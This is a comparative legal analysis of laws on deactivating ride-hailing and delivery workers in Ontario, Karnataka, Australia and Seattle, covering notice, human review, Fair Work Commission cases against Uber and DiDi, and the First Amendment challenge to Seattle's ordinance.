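Ontario's Digital Platform Workers' Rights Act, 2022 came into force on 1 July 2025. It covers ride-hailing, delivery and courier workers, whether or not they are employees. A platform that removes a worker's access must explain why in writing. If the removal lasts 24 hours or longer, the platform must also give two weeks' written notice. This includes most suspensions, so a platform can't avoid giving notice by calling a three-week block temporary.

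The main exception to the notice requirement is for wilful misconduct, and the government can add others by regulation. Platforms are likely to rely on the misconduct exception in fraud cases, where workers most need time to respond.

The Act does not give workers a right to speak to a person or to have anyone review the decision, so software could remove a driver's access and generate the explanation. The driver can complain to the province's labour ministry, whose compliance officers investigate, and the Ontario Labour Relations Board can review their orders. He also has a right to have disputes about his work resolved in Ontario, so a platform can no longer require a driver like Heller to take his dispute to Amsterdam. The Act regulates notice and explanations, but does not require the platform to have a good reason for removing a driver's access.

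Ontario's law is better than Article 15 on explanations, because the worker gets one without asking, whether a person or a system made the decision. But it does not meet even the weakest reading of the convention's review requirement. If Canada ratified the convention, Ontario would have to add a review procedure.

Unless the misconduct exception applies, the platform should have given the courier notice on day 0 and let her work until day 14, which would have given her about 40 more paid hours. The platform will say that she stole the order. If she delivered it, she committed no misconduct, but she would have to show this through a complaint while out of work. The Act does not require the platform to answer the review request she makes on day 10.

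### Karnataka

The Indian state of Karnataka introduced its law as an emergency ordinance in May 2025 and replaced it later that year with the Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2025. Much of the Act deals with setting up a welfare board and a fund, which platforms finance through a fee on what they pay workers. The Act also regulates how platforms end their relationships with workers.

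A platform's contract must list the grounds for termination. The platform may not terminate a worker without valid written reasons and 14 days' notice. The exception to the notice requirement appears aimed at bodily harm, which would make it much narrower than Ontario's. A platform could immediately cut off a driver accused of assaulting a passenger, but would have to let a courier accused of stealing a meal keep working for two weeks.

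Karnataka's requirement that reasons be "valid" also goes further than Ontario's law, because workers can dispute the reasons themselves as well as missing paperwork. Larger platforms must have an internal committee to resolve disputes, and workers can take a grievance to a state officer and then appeal. People therefore hear the dispute at some stage, although these general complaint procedures were not designed to review automated decisions. Platforms must also tell workers about the automated systems that affect their ratings, pay and allocation of work, which is close to what Article 13 of the convention requires.

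The notice rule is written for termination, so a platform could argue that it has only suspended the courier while it investigates the missing order. If that argument succeeded, she could lose weeks of income before the 14-day notice period began. If it failed, the platform would have broken the law on day 0 by blocking her without notice, and she should have been able to work another 40 paid hours. On day 10 she could take the case to the platform's committee or the state officer and argue that a theft that never happened is not a valid reason.

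A worker may have difficulty getting the law enforced. Fines in Karnataka range from 5,000 rupees (roughly $60) to 100,000 rupees, which is very little for a large platform. It is unclear how often the authorities in Karnataka or Ontario have acted against a platform over a wrongful deactivation.

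## Australia's unfair deactivation law

Australian drivers and couriers can challenge a deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. If the Commission finds the deactivation unfair, it can order the platform to restore the worker's access and pay their lost earnings. The law applies whether software or an employee blocked the account, so the parties don't have to argue about how much a human contributed to the decision, which Uber and its drivers disputed in Amsterdam.

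Before the law took effect, Murray Watt, then Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations, noted in *Better workplace protections for rideshare, food delivery and truck drivers* that Australia had no consistent national rules on ending these workers' contracts. The new rules are part of the Fair Work Act 2009 and cover deactivations since 26 February 2025. Watt issued the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, which sets out the procedure for removing a worker. According to the minister's *Explanatory Statement, Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024), the Act aims for "quick, flexible and informal procedures" that balance the needs of platforms and workers.

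Under Australian law, a platform deactivates a worker if it modifies, suspends or ends their access and they can no longer work, or can barely work. The Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) quotes an earlier ruling, *Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services*, on what this covers. A platform can deactivate the same person more than once, for example by suspending them during an investigation and closing their account afterwards. It can also deactivate someone without changing anything in the app, for example by barring a delivery driver from the depots where they collect parcels. A courier who only gets fewer offers has probably not been deactivated, although the EU directive would treat this as a restriction.

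### Who can apply

The law protects "employee-like" workers, meaning self-employed people who do all or most of the work themselves and meet at least two of three conditions: little bargaining power, earnings no higher than an employee's for comparable work, and little authority over how they work.

The worker must also have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months. The Code, formally the *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* by the Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations (2024), treats work as regular if it averages 60 paid hours a month or if the worker does paid work on an average of three days a week. Time spent waiting for jobs does not count, so a driver who is online for 25 hours a week but has passengers for only 13 falls just short of 60 hours a month. He may still qualify if he drives on three days a week, or if he can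 persuade the Commission that his work is regular in some other way.

Taking time off does not necessarily end a worker's protection. HRD's *Uber loses battle over driver's nine-week overseas break* describes the case of Ravi Bhadaliya, who had driven for Uber since December 2020. Uber deactivated him when he returned in February 2026 after almost nine weeks off. Uber argued that the law no longer protected him, but the Commission disagreed. The Code supports this result because it allows for weeks in which a worker chooses not to work.

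This law does not protect people who have been on a platform for less than six months. A platform can close a five-month-old account without following the Code, even if it has mistaken the worker for someone else.

The law also has an earnings cap, which the law firm HR Legal (2025) put at A$183,100 a year in November 2025. Few drivers or couriers are likely to reach it.

A worker has 21 days after the deactivation takes effect to apply to the Commission, which can extend the period only in exceptional circumstances. She must also pay a fee unless the Commission waives it. Asking the platform to reconsider does not automatically give her more time, so a worker who waits for the platform's answer may lose her right to apply.

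### The steps in the Deactivation Code

The government amended the Code on 11 June 2026 through the *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Amendment Instrument 2026* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). The original version governs deactivations before that date. Workers deactivated since then need the amended text, because any of the original steps may have changed.

The original procedure normally begins with a written warning. The platform must explain what is wrong and state that the worker risks deactivation if she does not fix it within a reasonable time. This suits problems such as low ratings or repeated lateness, which a worker may be able to correct.

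The platform can skip the warning if it reasonably believes the matter calls for an immediate block, or that it can't be expected to let the worker continue. The Code's examples include safety risks, the loss of a licence, fraud, and conduct the platform refers to the police. A single customer complaint may be enough to justify skipping the warning.

The platform must then send a preliminary deactivation notice. The notice gives the reason, says the platform is considering ending the worker's access, and explains that she can respond and ask for a discussion. It must contain enough information for a reasonable person in her position to understand it. The platform may suspend her before sending the notice, but must then send it as soon as reasonably practicable.

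The worker can reply orally or in writing. If she asks for a discussion, the platform must make a representative available within a reasonable time. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, described this as the option of speaking with a person instead of an automated support system. She can bring someone to the discussion to support her, such as a union official, but not a lawyer acting professionally.

A "human representative" of the platform must consider the reply and anything the worker said in the discussion. The platform must also make any further inquiries that the reply reasonably calls for. For example, if a courier replies that she left the meal with a neighbour, the platform may have to ask the customer about it.

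This is the Code's version of human review. It happens before the platform makes its final decision, and it is fairly limited. If the worker does not reply, no human has to look at the case. If the worker replies, a human must consider the reply, but the Code leaves the decision to the "operator", meaning the company. The human needs no particular training or authority and can be the person who proposed the deactivation. A platform could argue that software may make the decision after an employee reads the reply, but it would be hard to claim that the employee had really considered the reply if she could not influence the outcome.

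The platform may end the worker's access only if it has a valid reason and believes, on reasonable grounds, that it has established that reason. The Code lists many possible reasons, including unsafe driving, harassment, fraud and the loss of a licence. Another is failing to meet the platform's quality or service standards, provided that the standard is reasonable and the worker knew about it. A platform can therefore deactivate someone for low ratings, but not for falling below an unreasonable or secret minimum.

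If a notice follows a complaint that would justify deactivation if true, and the worker does not reply or does not adequately address it, the Code treats the platform as having a valid reason and reasonable grounds for deactivation. An unanswered complaint can therefore be enough to end a worker's access, even if the complaint is false.

The final notice must state the reason for the deactivation, when it takes effect, and when and how the worker will receive any money the platform owes her. If the platform decides not to deactivate her, it must lift any suspension. Whenever it restores a worker's access, it must give her the same access and data as before, and her status or ranking may not be lower. Otherwise a courier might get her account back but be last in line for good shifts.

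The Code requires reasonable efforts to finish these steps within a reasonable time, but sets no fixed number of days for any of them. The EU directive, by contrast, gives platforms two weeks to answer a request for review. The Code's flexibility lets a platform deal quickly with an expired licence and take longer over a disputed assault allegation, but a worker cannot easily tell when a delay has become unlawful.

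### Why one missed step can decide a case

A deactivation that complied with the Code is not unfair. If the platform broke the Code, the Commission looks at the merits and decides for itself whether the worker did what the platform alleges.

| Situation | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| The platform followed the Code | Whether the reason was serious enough, and whether the platform had reasonable grounds to believe it |
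| The platform did not follow the Code | Whether the worker probably did what the platform alleges, which steps the platform missed, and anything else relevant |
| The platform relies on serious misconduct | Whether the worker probably did it, and whether it meets the legal definition |
| The platform suspended the worker for no more than seven business days | Whether the platform reasonably believed that a safety risk, dishonesty, a licensing breach or an investigation of one of these justified the suspension |

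The Fair Work Commission's *Anwar Kareem Al Hussein v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) quotes a member's explanation, from an earlier case, that when the platform has followed the Code, the Commission considers whether the reason is sound and serious enough to justify deactivation. This is a question "of characterisation, not proof", and the Commission does not determine whether the worker did what was alleged.

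This gives platforms a strong incentive to follow the procedure. It also means that a mistaken deactivation can be lawful. Suppose a platform follows every step and deactivates a courier because of convincing evidence that she stole a meal. If a neighbour's doorbell camera later shows her delivering it, the deactivation may still have been legally fair, because the platform had reasonable grounds at the time.

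The Code does not apply to serious misconduct, and a deactivation because of it can't be unfair. Serious misconduct includes sexual harassment, conduct that causes a serious and imminent risk to someone's safety or to the platform's business, and deliberate behaviour inconsistent with continued access. The Full Bench, which hears the Commission's appeals and some other important cases, has held that a platform relying on this exception must prove the misconduct, so it can't skip the Code's procedure just by calling a grave complaint serious misconduct. A reasonable belief is not enough, and more serious allegations call for stronger evidence.

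### A driver who was already back at work

In *Hotak*, the Full Bench decided whether a platform could end a case by restoring the account before the hearing. Mohammad Hotak, an Uber driver in Adelaide, picked up three passengers late one evening in March 2025. One of them told Uber Hotak had threatened them with a baseball bat. He denied having a weapon. He said he had asked them to leave because they were taking drugs in his car, and that they had attacked him from behind. He called the emergency number immediately and reported the incident at a police station.

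Uber sent a preliminary notice five days after the incident, and Hotak replied the same day. Uber ended his access on 8 April. He applied to the Commission, and Uber restored his access on 19 May, just before its response was due. By the hearing, he had completed more than 150 further trips.

Uber accepted that it could not show the deactivation was fair, but argued that the Commission had nothing to remedy because Hotak was no longer "deactivated". The Act allows an order for lost pay only alongside an order for reactivation, and prohibits separate compensation, so Uber argued that the Commission could not order lost pay either. Uber also said that this reading would encourage platforms to reconsider doubtful deactivations without the expense of a hearing.

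The Transport Workers' Union, which represented Hotak, replied that a platform could then wait for months, restore the account the day before the ruling and owe nothing. The union also pointed out that the Act exempts some suspensions of up to seven business days. That exemption would be pointless if a worker lost her claim whenever a suspension ended.

The Full Bench rejected Uber's argument, ordered reactivation, and told the parties to work out the lost pay. Platforms still have a reason to correct their mistakes early, because the amount they owe stops growing once the worker is reactivated.

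The ruling also affects workers' protection after their accounts are restored. A deactivation interrupts a worker's record of regular work, so Uber could have restored an account and then closed it again before the driver had completed another six months. The Commission can prevent this by ordering the platform to treat the worker as if he had kept working.

### An accusation that Uber could not prove

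Anwar Kareem Al Hussein had driven for Uber for almost nine years and completed more than 20,000 trips. In May 2025 the New South Wales police asked Uber for information about a passenger's complaint, and Uber suspended him the next day. An employee then phoned the person whose account had paid for the ride. That person had not been in the car but said a friend had reported that the driver hugged and kissed her without her consent.

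Twelve minutes after that call began, an employee rang Al Hussein. She told him that a rider had reported "unwanted sexual contact" and asked whether he knew why. She did not mention hugging or kissing. He denied any such contact. Uber's preliminary notice gave him seven days to respond and two days to request a discussion. He asked for a discussion three times, but nobody called him. Uber ended his access on 10 June.

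Uber told the Commission that this was serious misconduct, but did not bring evidence from the passenger, the account holder, the employee who had spoken to them or the employee who had made the decision. Its only witness was a manager who had read the file and described what other, unnamed employees had thought. Uber also relied on location data showing that Al Hussein had stayed near the passenger's home for 21 minutes after the trip. He said he had been waiting for another job. Uber had not asked him about this before deactivating him.

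Commissioner Sloan found that Uber had not proved misconduct, so the Code applied. Uber had broken it by failing to hold the discussion. Uber claimed in its written submission that Al Hussein had never asked for one, but its witness admitted that he had and blamed "purely a systems error". Sloan then considered the merits and found no valid reason for the deactivation. He stressed that the alleged conduct would be entirely unacceptable if it had happened, and he made no finding that Uber should have disregarded the riders' concerns.

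The ruling shows how little Uber's records could prove when nobody who had taken part in the events or the decision gave evidence. It does not establish that Al Hussein was innocent. Humans took part at every stage of this case, and two employees phoned the people involved. The most obvious failings were that the driver did not know exactly what Uber accused him of and that nobody called him back.

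Sloan ordered Uber to restore Al Hussein's access by 31 October and pay his lost earnings. The Commission calculates lost earnings by taking the worker's average earnings before the deactivation, then subtracting costs the worker avoided, such as fuel and Uber's fees, and income from work they would not otherwise have done. Al Hussein had earned an average of A$1,991 a week, so 20 weeks without access would come to almost A$40,000 before costs.

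Uber suspended him on 25 May, but the calculation started on 10 June, so it left out just over two weeks. He might have been able to challenge the suspension as a separate deactivation, but he applied on 25 June, after the 21-day limit for doing so had passed.

### Other results, including Uber's wins

The Commission has also ruled against DiDi, a ride-hailing company. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) summarises the case of a 66-year-old driver whom a passenger had accused of racist behaviour. DiDi suspended him, extended the suspension, and deactivated him permanently on 27 January 2026. The Commission found that DiDi had not complied with the Code and ordered the company to reactivate him. Although he had applied before he received the final notice, the Commission could still deal with the permanent deactivation.

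Uber has also won cases. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026) reported one of them on 30 November. The driver, surnamed Anwar, is not Anwar Kareem Al Hussein. Four riders had complained that he was rude and aggressive, and one complaint involved suggestive remarks to two young women. Uber sent him a preliminary notice, considered his response, and ended his access on 21 September 2025. The Commission dismissed his application, the Full Bench refused him permission to appeal, and the Federal Court rejected his challenge.

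In the Federal Court, Anwar argued that the hearing file had omitted documents Uber had been forced to produce. The court explained that such documents do not automatically become evidence. Anwar had used a large language model to prepare his submissions, and the court attributed the misconceptions in his argument to its use. The court dismissed the case without a full hearing because he had no reasonable prospect of success, and ordered him to pay costs because he had brought it without reasonable cause.

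The Federal Court considered whether the Full Bench had made a jurisdictional error, which roughly means exceeding its legal powers or failing to use them properly. It did not decide whether Anwar had been rude to his passengers. A worker who disagrees with the Commission about the facts therefore has little to gain from going to court, and may end up owing money.

Some claims fail because the law does not cover them. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), a summary of a different case with the same title, concerns a driver who first thought Uber had deactivated him in June 2026. Uber had actually deactivated him in July 2020, long before the law existed, so the Commission dismissed his application.

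The original Code was in force when Uber deactivated Hotak, Al Hussein, Anwar and Bhadaliya, and when DiDi deactivated its driver. No version of the Code covered the 2020 deactivation.

These cases do not show how often workers win, because disputes that the parties settle or drop may never produce a published decision. The Commission's file numbers give a rough idea of how many applications it receives. Hotak's first application, on 9 April 2025, was number 38 that year, and Al Hussein's, on 25 June, was number 134. If the Commission numbers applications consecutively, it received about nine a week between those dates. At least one was a repeat, because Hotak dropped his first application and filed another.

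The procedure has not been especially quick. Al Hussein waited four months from his application to the decision and Hotak waited five, although *Hotak* raised a new legal question that the Full Bench had to settle. Al Hussein did no paid work in the months before his hearing and relied on welfare payments. An order for lost pay can later make up much of the financial loss, but it does not help a worker pay rent while the case is pending.

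### Passenger safety, privacy and a fair hearing

Uber argues that the law endangers passengers. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that the company raised its concerns with Victoria's transport safety regulator after the Commission ordered it to take back a driver accused of dangerous driving.

Three passengers had complained about this driver within four months. One said the driver had swerved and hit potholes while texting and using YouTube, and had driven nearly 50 km/h over the speed limit. The other two accused him of speeding while using Instagram or making phone calls. Uber said its records showed him driving at 93 km/h in a 60 zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone. The driver denied the allegations, pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips and suggested that the passengers had been drunk.

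Commissioner Stephen Crawford found the deactivation unfair. The passengers had not given evidence, while the driver's account had held up in cross-examination. Crawford thought it conceivable that the passengers had complained because they disliked the driver. He did not accept Uber's speed figures because the company had not supplied enough of the raw data behind them. Uber had also given the driver too little detail about the complaints for him to respond properly.

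Uber appealed and asked the Commission to suspend the reactivation order in the meantime. It objected that Crawford had decided the case without hearing live evidence, although his decision relied heavily on the driver's credibility. It also said he had disregarded the risk of revealing who had complained. Uber's head of safety, Nicole Ashcroft, called on the federal government to prioritise changing the law.

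Uber's concern is reasonable. One passenger might invent a complaint out of dislike, but three unconnected passengers are less likely to make up similar stories within four months. If the Commission is wrong about this driver, a future passenger could die in a crash. That harm would be irreversible, while a worker who wrongly loses an account can recover some of the money later.

However, Uber could have addressed the main weakness in its speeding case without involving the passengers. If it had a reliable record of someone driving at 89 km/h in a 40 zone, it could have given the Commission the underlying data and told the driver when and where each incident happened. Michael Kaine, the union's national secretary, said Uber could not "even agree with itself on its data" and called for "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms". But human involvement alone would not have solved this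 problem, just as it did not solve it for Al Hussein.

According to So, another of the disputed reactivations involved 16 claims of misconduct against a driver, including speeding, using a phone, causing a crash and making sexualised comments. McNamara (2026) appears to describe the same case in *Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints*, reporting that the driver won because Uber had not followed the Code. Results like this worry Uber most. But the Code lets a platform suspend a driver immediately for safety reasons and then investigate, so following it would not have required Uber to let him keep driving.

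The conflict is harder to resolve in cases of alleged sexual misconduct, where there may be no data to show what happened. A driver needs details to defend himself, but those details may identify the passenger, and he may know where she lives because he drove her home. Passengers may also stop reporting harassment if they expect to face the driver at a hearing. The Code therefore lets a platform withhold information about a person if it reasonably believes that disclosing it may put that person at risk.

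This exception can protect a passenger's identity without keeping the accusation vague. Uber could have told Al Hussein that a passenger had reported a hug and a kiss at the end of a trip on 23 May, without naming her. He might still have guessed who she was, but before Uber decided, he could have given his account of the 21 minutes.

Proving the accusation at the Commission is more difficult. If the passenger does not give evidence, the platform has to rely on what she told someone else, and the driver's lawyer or union can't question her. Sloan indicated that Uber should at least have called the employee who took the report to confirm the record was accurate. That would have been better than an anonymous transcript, but in Al Hussein's case the employee had spoken only to a friend of the passenger. A recorded interview in which someone put the driver's version to the passenger would have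 carried more weight, though it would also have required much more of her than filling in a form in an app.

A platform can also face legal trouble for doing too little about complaints. *Uber hits a speed bump over alleged mistreatment of female passengers* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the law firm Slater and Gordon is investigating a possible class action over Uber's response to reports of sexual assault and harassment by drivers. Uber therefore has reasons other than software or cost to remove drivers quickly.

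Regulators could take over some of the investigation. Since 1 August 2026, according to Safe Transport Victoria's *CPV industry reforms*, companies that take bookings for taxis and similar services in Victoria have had to report to the state's safety regulator any complaints alleging sexual assault, sexual harassment or physical threats. If the regulator investigated and withdrew a driver's accreditation, the platform would have a valid reason to remove the driver without proving the original complaint.

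The original Code also lists conduct that leads to a report to a regulator as a possible reason for deactivation. A platform that must report every complaint of a certain kind might argue that its own report justifies removing the driver. The better reading is that the driver must actually have engaged in the conduct. Otherwise, a platform could deactivate a driver over an untested allegation just because it had to report it.

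### The courier case in Australia

The courier in the invented example qualifies for protection if she is self-employed and meets the conditions for an employee-like worker. She works 20 paid hours a week, or about 87 a month, which is well above 60, and she has worked for eight months. At those hours, she would have to earn more than A$176 an hour to exceed the November 2025 earnings cap.

The block on day 0 counts as a deactivation even if the platform calls it a suspension, because she can no longer work. The platform could defend a short suspension if it reasonably believed she had been dishonest, or that it needed to block her to investigate this. The exemption for such a suspension covers seven business days, which end between day 9 and day 11 if there are no public holidays. By then she will have lost 26 to 31 hours of paid work, and the Act gives her no remedy if the suspension meets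 these conditions.

If the suspension lasts longer, it matters whether the platform followed the Code. Under the Code's original version, the platform could block her without warning over suspected fraud, and the customer's complaint might be enough to justify the block. But it had to send her a preliminary notice as soon as reasonably practicable. If it closed her account on day 0 without giving her a chance to respond, it broke the Code, unless it can prove that she stole the meal and that this was serious misconduct.

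Her request on day 10 may be too late. If the platform sent a proper notice on day 0 with the time limits that Uber gave Al Hussein, she had until day 2 to request a discussion and until day 7 to reply. Because she did neither, the platform could treat the unanswered complaint as a valid reason for deactivation. She could object that the time limits were unreasonably short, especially the two days, or that the notice was too vague to answer. If the Commission rejected both arguments, she could lose without anyone deciding whether she had delivered the order.

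If she is still in time, a human must consider her explanation, and the platform must make any inquiries it reasonably calls for, such as checking the GPS record. The platform has no fixed deadline to answer, but she should not wait long, because she must challenge the original block at the Commission by day 21, when she will have lost 60 hours of work. If the platform later closes her account permanently, that could be a separate deactivation with its own 21-day limit, but a claim about it might not cover the weeks before the closure.

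If she applied on day 21 and her case took as long as Al Hussein's, she would have a decision around day 142, after losing about 406 hours of work. To prove theft, the platform would need more than the customer's report and its own fraud flag, since both could come from the same false complaint. If she won, the Commission could order the platform to restore her account and pay for the lost hours, minus the costs she had avoided and any replacement income. Earnings from a second delivery app would count as replacement income only if they came from extra work she did because of the block.

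## Seattle's deactivation ordinance and other American laws

The United States has no national deactivation law like Australia's, so a blocked worker's rights depend on her state or city. Seattle has some of the most detailed rules. Under Seattle City Council's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance (*Ordinance 126878*, 2023), a delivery company must be able to prove that a courier broke a reasonable rule, show her its evidence and answer her objections within two weeks. The law took effect on 1 January 2025. Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart have fought parts of it in court since December 2024.

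The council acted after workers reported that companies had deactivated them over low ratings, false customer reports and algorithmic errors, often without explanation. It also found that many companies had no process for a person to reconsider individual cases, and little incentive to create one.

### Which companies and workers it covers

The ordinance applies to companies that connect customers with workers through an app and have at least 250 such workers worldwide. It covers services such as food delivery, grocery shopping and pet sitting, but not ride-hailing or taxis. It therefore protects Uber Eats couriers but not Uber drivers who carry passengers. When the ordinance passed, the Seattle City Council (2023) noted that ride-hailing drivers already had deactivation protections under Washington State law.

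The ordinance covers a worker if at least a quarter of her jobs in the previous 180 days involved work in Seattle, or if the deactivation relates to something that happened while she was working there. It requires no minimum period of work, whereas Australia requires six months. It does not cover people who count as the company's employees under the city's wage rules.

Deactivation includes any block or other "material restriction" of access to the app. The only exception is for suspensions of less than 48 hours that are unrelated to the worker's behaviour, such as those caused by a software failure or a snowstorm. Blocking a courier for even one hour on suspicion of fraud therefore counts as deactivation.

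### Permitted grounds and the standard of proof

A company can deactivate a worker only under a written policy that is reasonably related to its "safe and efficient operations". The ordinance lists eight kinds of policy that fail this test, including those that deactivate workers for working too few hours, rejecting offers, cancelling a job for good cause, contacting the company, making statements about pay or conditions, or asserting legal rights.

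The other two rules limit the use of evidence the council distrusted. A company may not deactivate a worker solely because of her average customer rating, because the council thought ratings were very likely to reflect racial and other bias. It also may not act on a background check or driving record unless the case involves egregious misconduct or another law requires it. The council cited estimates that 50 to 80% of FBI criminal records are inaccurate, often because police forces do not record how a case ended.

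Before deactivating a worker, the company must investigate fairly and objectively and show that the violation more likely than not took place. This is a higher standard than the Australian Code's, under which a platform can be justified in deactivating a worker over a false accusation that it reasonably believed. The company must also apply its rules consistently and consider the worker's record when deciding whether deactivation is a proportionate penalty. A courier who lost her account for being late three times could therefore argue that the penalty was too harsh, an argument the EU directive may not allow.

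### Notice and its exceptions

The company must give the worker written notice 14 days before the deactivation and again on the day it takes effect. The notice must state the policy and incidents involved, how long the deactivation will last, and how the worker can challenge it or fix the problem.

For egregious misconduct, the company only has to give notice by the time the block starts. The term covers assault, sexual harassment, threats, theft, fraud and failing to keep a valid driving licence. Traffic violations count only if the worker has had more than three violations or at-fault collisions in three years.

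Many accusations against couriers involve theft or fraud, so this exception may cover a large share of disputed cases. The company can block a worker based on an allegation alone, before it has finished investigating. It must then normally complete the investigation within 14 days. If something beyond its control, such as a police inquiry, causes a delay, it must tell the worker in writing the reason for the delay and when it expects to finish.

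### The records a worker receives

With the notice, the company must send the worker the records it relied on. These include the date, time and place of each incident and a copy of the evidence. The drivers in Amsterdam spent years in court trying to get comparable information from Uber.

The company can anonymise information about a customer if it reasonably believes that disclosure could endanger the customer. If a customer's complaint is the only basis for the deactivation, the company may provide a summary instead of the complaint. This is a significant gap, because a worker facing a single false complaint has the greatest need to know exactly what the customer alleged.

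Under the ordinance, a company that withholds records is presumed to have broken the law. It can rebut this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the one it has to meet for the deactivation itself.

### What human review requires

The council promised "human review of all deactivations" in its announcement. The ordinance itself requires a person's certification at two points, but it does not require a human to make the original decision.

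The first comes with the notice, when someone with the authority to reinstate the worker must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the records are true and accurate. This ordinarily happens two weeks before the block, or no later than the day of the block if the case involves alleged egregious misconduct. The certification covers only the records, so a person could truthfully sign it without considering whether the deactivation was justified.

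The second comes if the worker challenges the deactivation through the company's internal procedure, which she can do for up to 90 days after receiving notice. The company must review her challenge and reply within 14 days. A person with authority to reinstate her must certify the reply, which has to take one of three forms:

- evidence for the deactivation, with substantive answers to her questions and claims;
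- an explanation of the extraordinary circumstances that prevent an answer, with an expected date;
- a finding that she did not break the policy, in which case the company must reinstate her.

The ordinance requires that the reviewer be able to reinstate the worker, while the EU directive does not mention the reviewer's authority. Under both laws, though, software could draft the reply for an employee to sign. The ordinance does not require that employee to be trained or to be independent of whoever made the original decision. It also gives the worker no right to speak to anyone, although the council had complained that workers could not reach staff with the power to correct mistakes.

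Because the company must answer the points a worker raises, it takes a greater risk if someone signs the certification without properly reviewing the case. If a courier writes that the customer gave the wrong address and the certified reply does not mention the address, she can show from the reply alone that the company broke the ordinance.

### Remedies and the two stages of enforcement

A worker can sue or complain to the city once she receives the company's first reply or 14 days after she submitted her challenge, whichever comes first. She normally has three years from the violation to do so. If she wins in court, she can recover her lost pay with interest of up to 12% a year, additional damages of up to twice that pay, and her lawyer's fees. The court can also order other appropriate relief, which could include reinstatement. Workers can bring class actions.

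Going to court may still be difficult because many American platform contracts require workers to take disputes to arbitration. The ordinance accounts for this by letting the city give workers information about arbitration procedures. An arbitrator is independent of the platform, but the proceedings are usually private, so one worker's success may not help others.

Seattle's Office of Labor Standards can investigate companies, order them to pay lost earnings and impose penalties. The ordinance set the civil penalty for a first violation at up to $622.85 per worker, an amount that rises with inflation. The office's powers come in two stages.

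| Since 1 January 2025 | From 1 June 2027 |
|---|---|
| Written and reasonable deactivation policy | Fair and objective investigation |
| Notice of deactivation | Proof that the violation took place |
| Access to records | Consistent rules and a proportionate penalty |
| Internal challenge and reply within 14 days | Ban on discriminatory deactivations |
| Ban on retaliation | General ban on unwarranted deactivations |

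The city can therefore currently penalise a company for not sending a courier the GPS record, but it can't penalise the company for deactivating her when that record shows she delivered the order. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the city's guide to the law, confirms that the office may not yet investigate whether a company had a permissible reason. Workers can already sue over everything in the right-hand column.

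Companies must also send the city regular data, and the city may ask for the number of deactivations, challenges and reinstatements. The first reports were due by 31 July 2025. The detailed administrative rules had taken effect in June, almost six months after the ordinance.

### Uber and Instacart's lawsuit

Uber sued Seattle in December 2024, shortly before the ordinance took effect, and Instacart joined the case. The companies objected to the requirements that a company give workers a written deactivation policy and that the policy be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. They did not challenge the ban on unwarranted deactivations or the internal review procedure.

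The companies argued that these requirements violated the free speech protections of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, because the city was forcing them to write a document and dictating its contents. According to Courthouse News, Uber's lawyer David Zionts said at the appeal hearing that the city could not explain why it needed "a direct standalone regulation of the contents of a written policy" to achieve its economic aims. The companies also argued that the ordinance was too vague for them to know which policies it allowed.

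Uber also argued that the ordinance restricted its freedom of association by forcing it to keep unsafe or unreliable couriers on its platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Fail to Block Seattle Courier Deactivation Rules* (2025). It did not pursue this third argument on appeal. The claim about unsafe couriers is hard to reconcile with the ordinance's text, which lets a company block a courier immediately over an allegation of dangerous behaviour. The argument is stronger for couriers who are only unreliable, because the company must give them two weeks' notice and prove its case.

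On 31 December 2024 Judge Marsha Pechman of the federal district court refused to suspend the ordinance while the case continued. She held that it regulated how companies deactivate workers and affected the companies' speech only incidentally. She also did not find the word "reasonable" vague. In her view, the companies understood the ordinance well enough but had a "fundamental disagreement" with the city about which policies served safety and efficiency.

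The companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which ruled against them on 4 March 2026 in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle*. Two of the three judges agreed that the ordinance regulates conduct. They compared it to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which regulates conduct even though it forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. Uber and Instacart also remain free to criticise the ordinance, even in the same message that sets out their policy.

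The majority added that the ordinance would survive even if it did regulate speech. A deactivation policy would then be commercial speech, which receives less protection. A government can require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not too burdensome. The judges thought a single webpage would be enough to comply. They said two earlier cases, in which social media companies had to report to the government on subjects such as hate speech, were different because Seattle's ordinance concerns only what a company tells its own workers.

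Judge Mark Bennett disagreed on the free speech question. He pointed out that the city can already penalise a company for its written policy but cannot enforce the ban on unwarranted deactivations until June 2027, so he did not see the policy requirement as a side effect of the ban. He also thought that a company has to weigh safety against efficiency when it writes such a policy, and that the policy is therefore a potentially controversial opinion, not a fact.

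The first point is a good one, although the majority replied that workers can already sue over unwarranted deactivations. The second is too broad. Almost any workplace rule reflects a judgment about competing aims, and if that made the rule a controversial opinion, a government could hardly ever require an employer to show its rules to its staff. Bennett wanted the district court to reconsider the case under a stricter test, and would not have struck the ordinance down himself.

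All three judges rejected the vagueness argument. Under the ban on deactivations based "solely" on ratings, for example, a company can still deactivate a worker if it also considers customers' written comments. The majority suggested that ratings should be treated cautiously in this industry because a passenger can judge whether a driver is safe, but someone who receives a meal usually cannot.

Seattle called the ruling "a major victory" in its Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*. But the appeal concerned only whether to suspend the ordinance during the lawsuit, so the case is not over. The companies have asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Seattle opposed the request in June, arguing that the companies were trying to turn an ordinary worker protection law into a speech case, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber,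 Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

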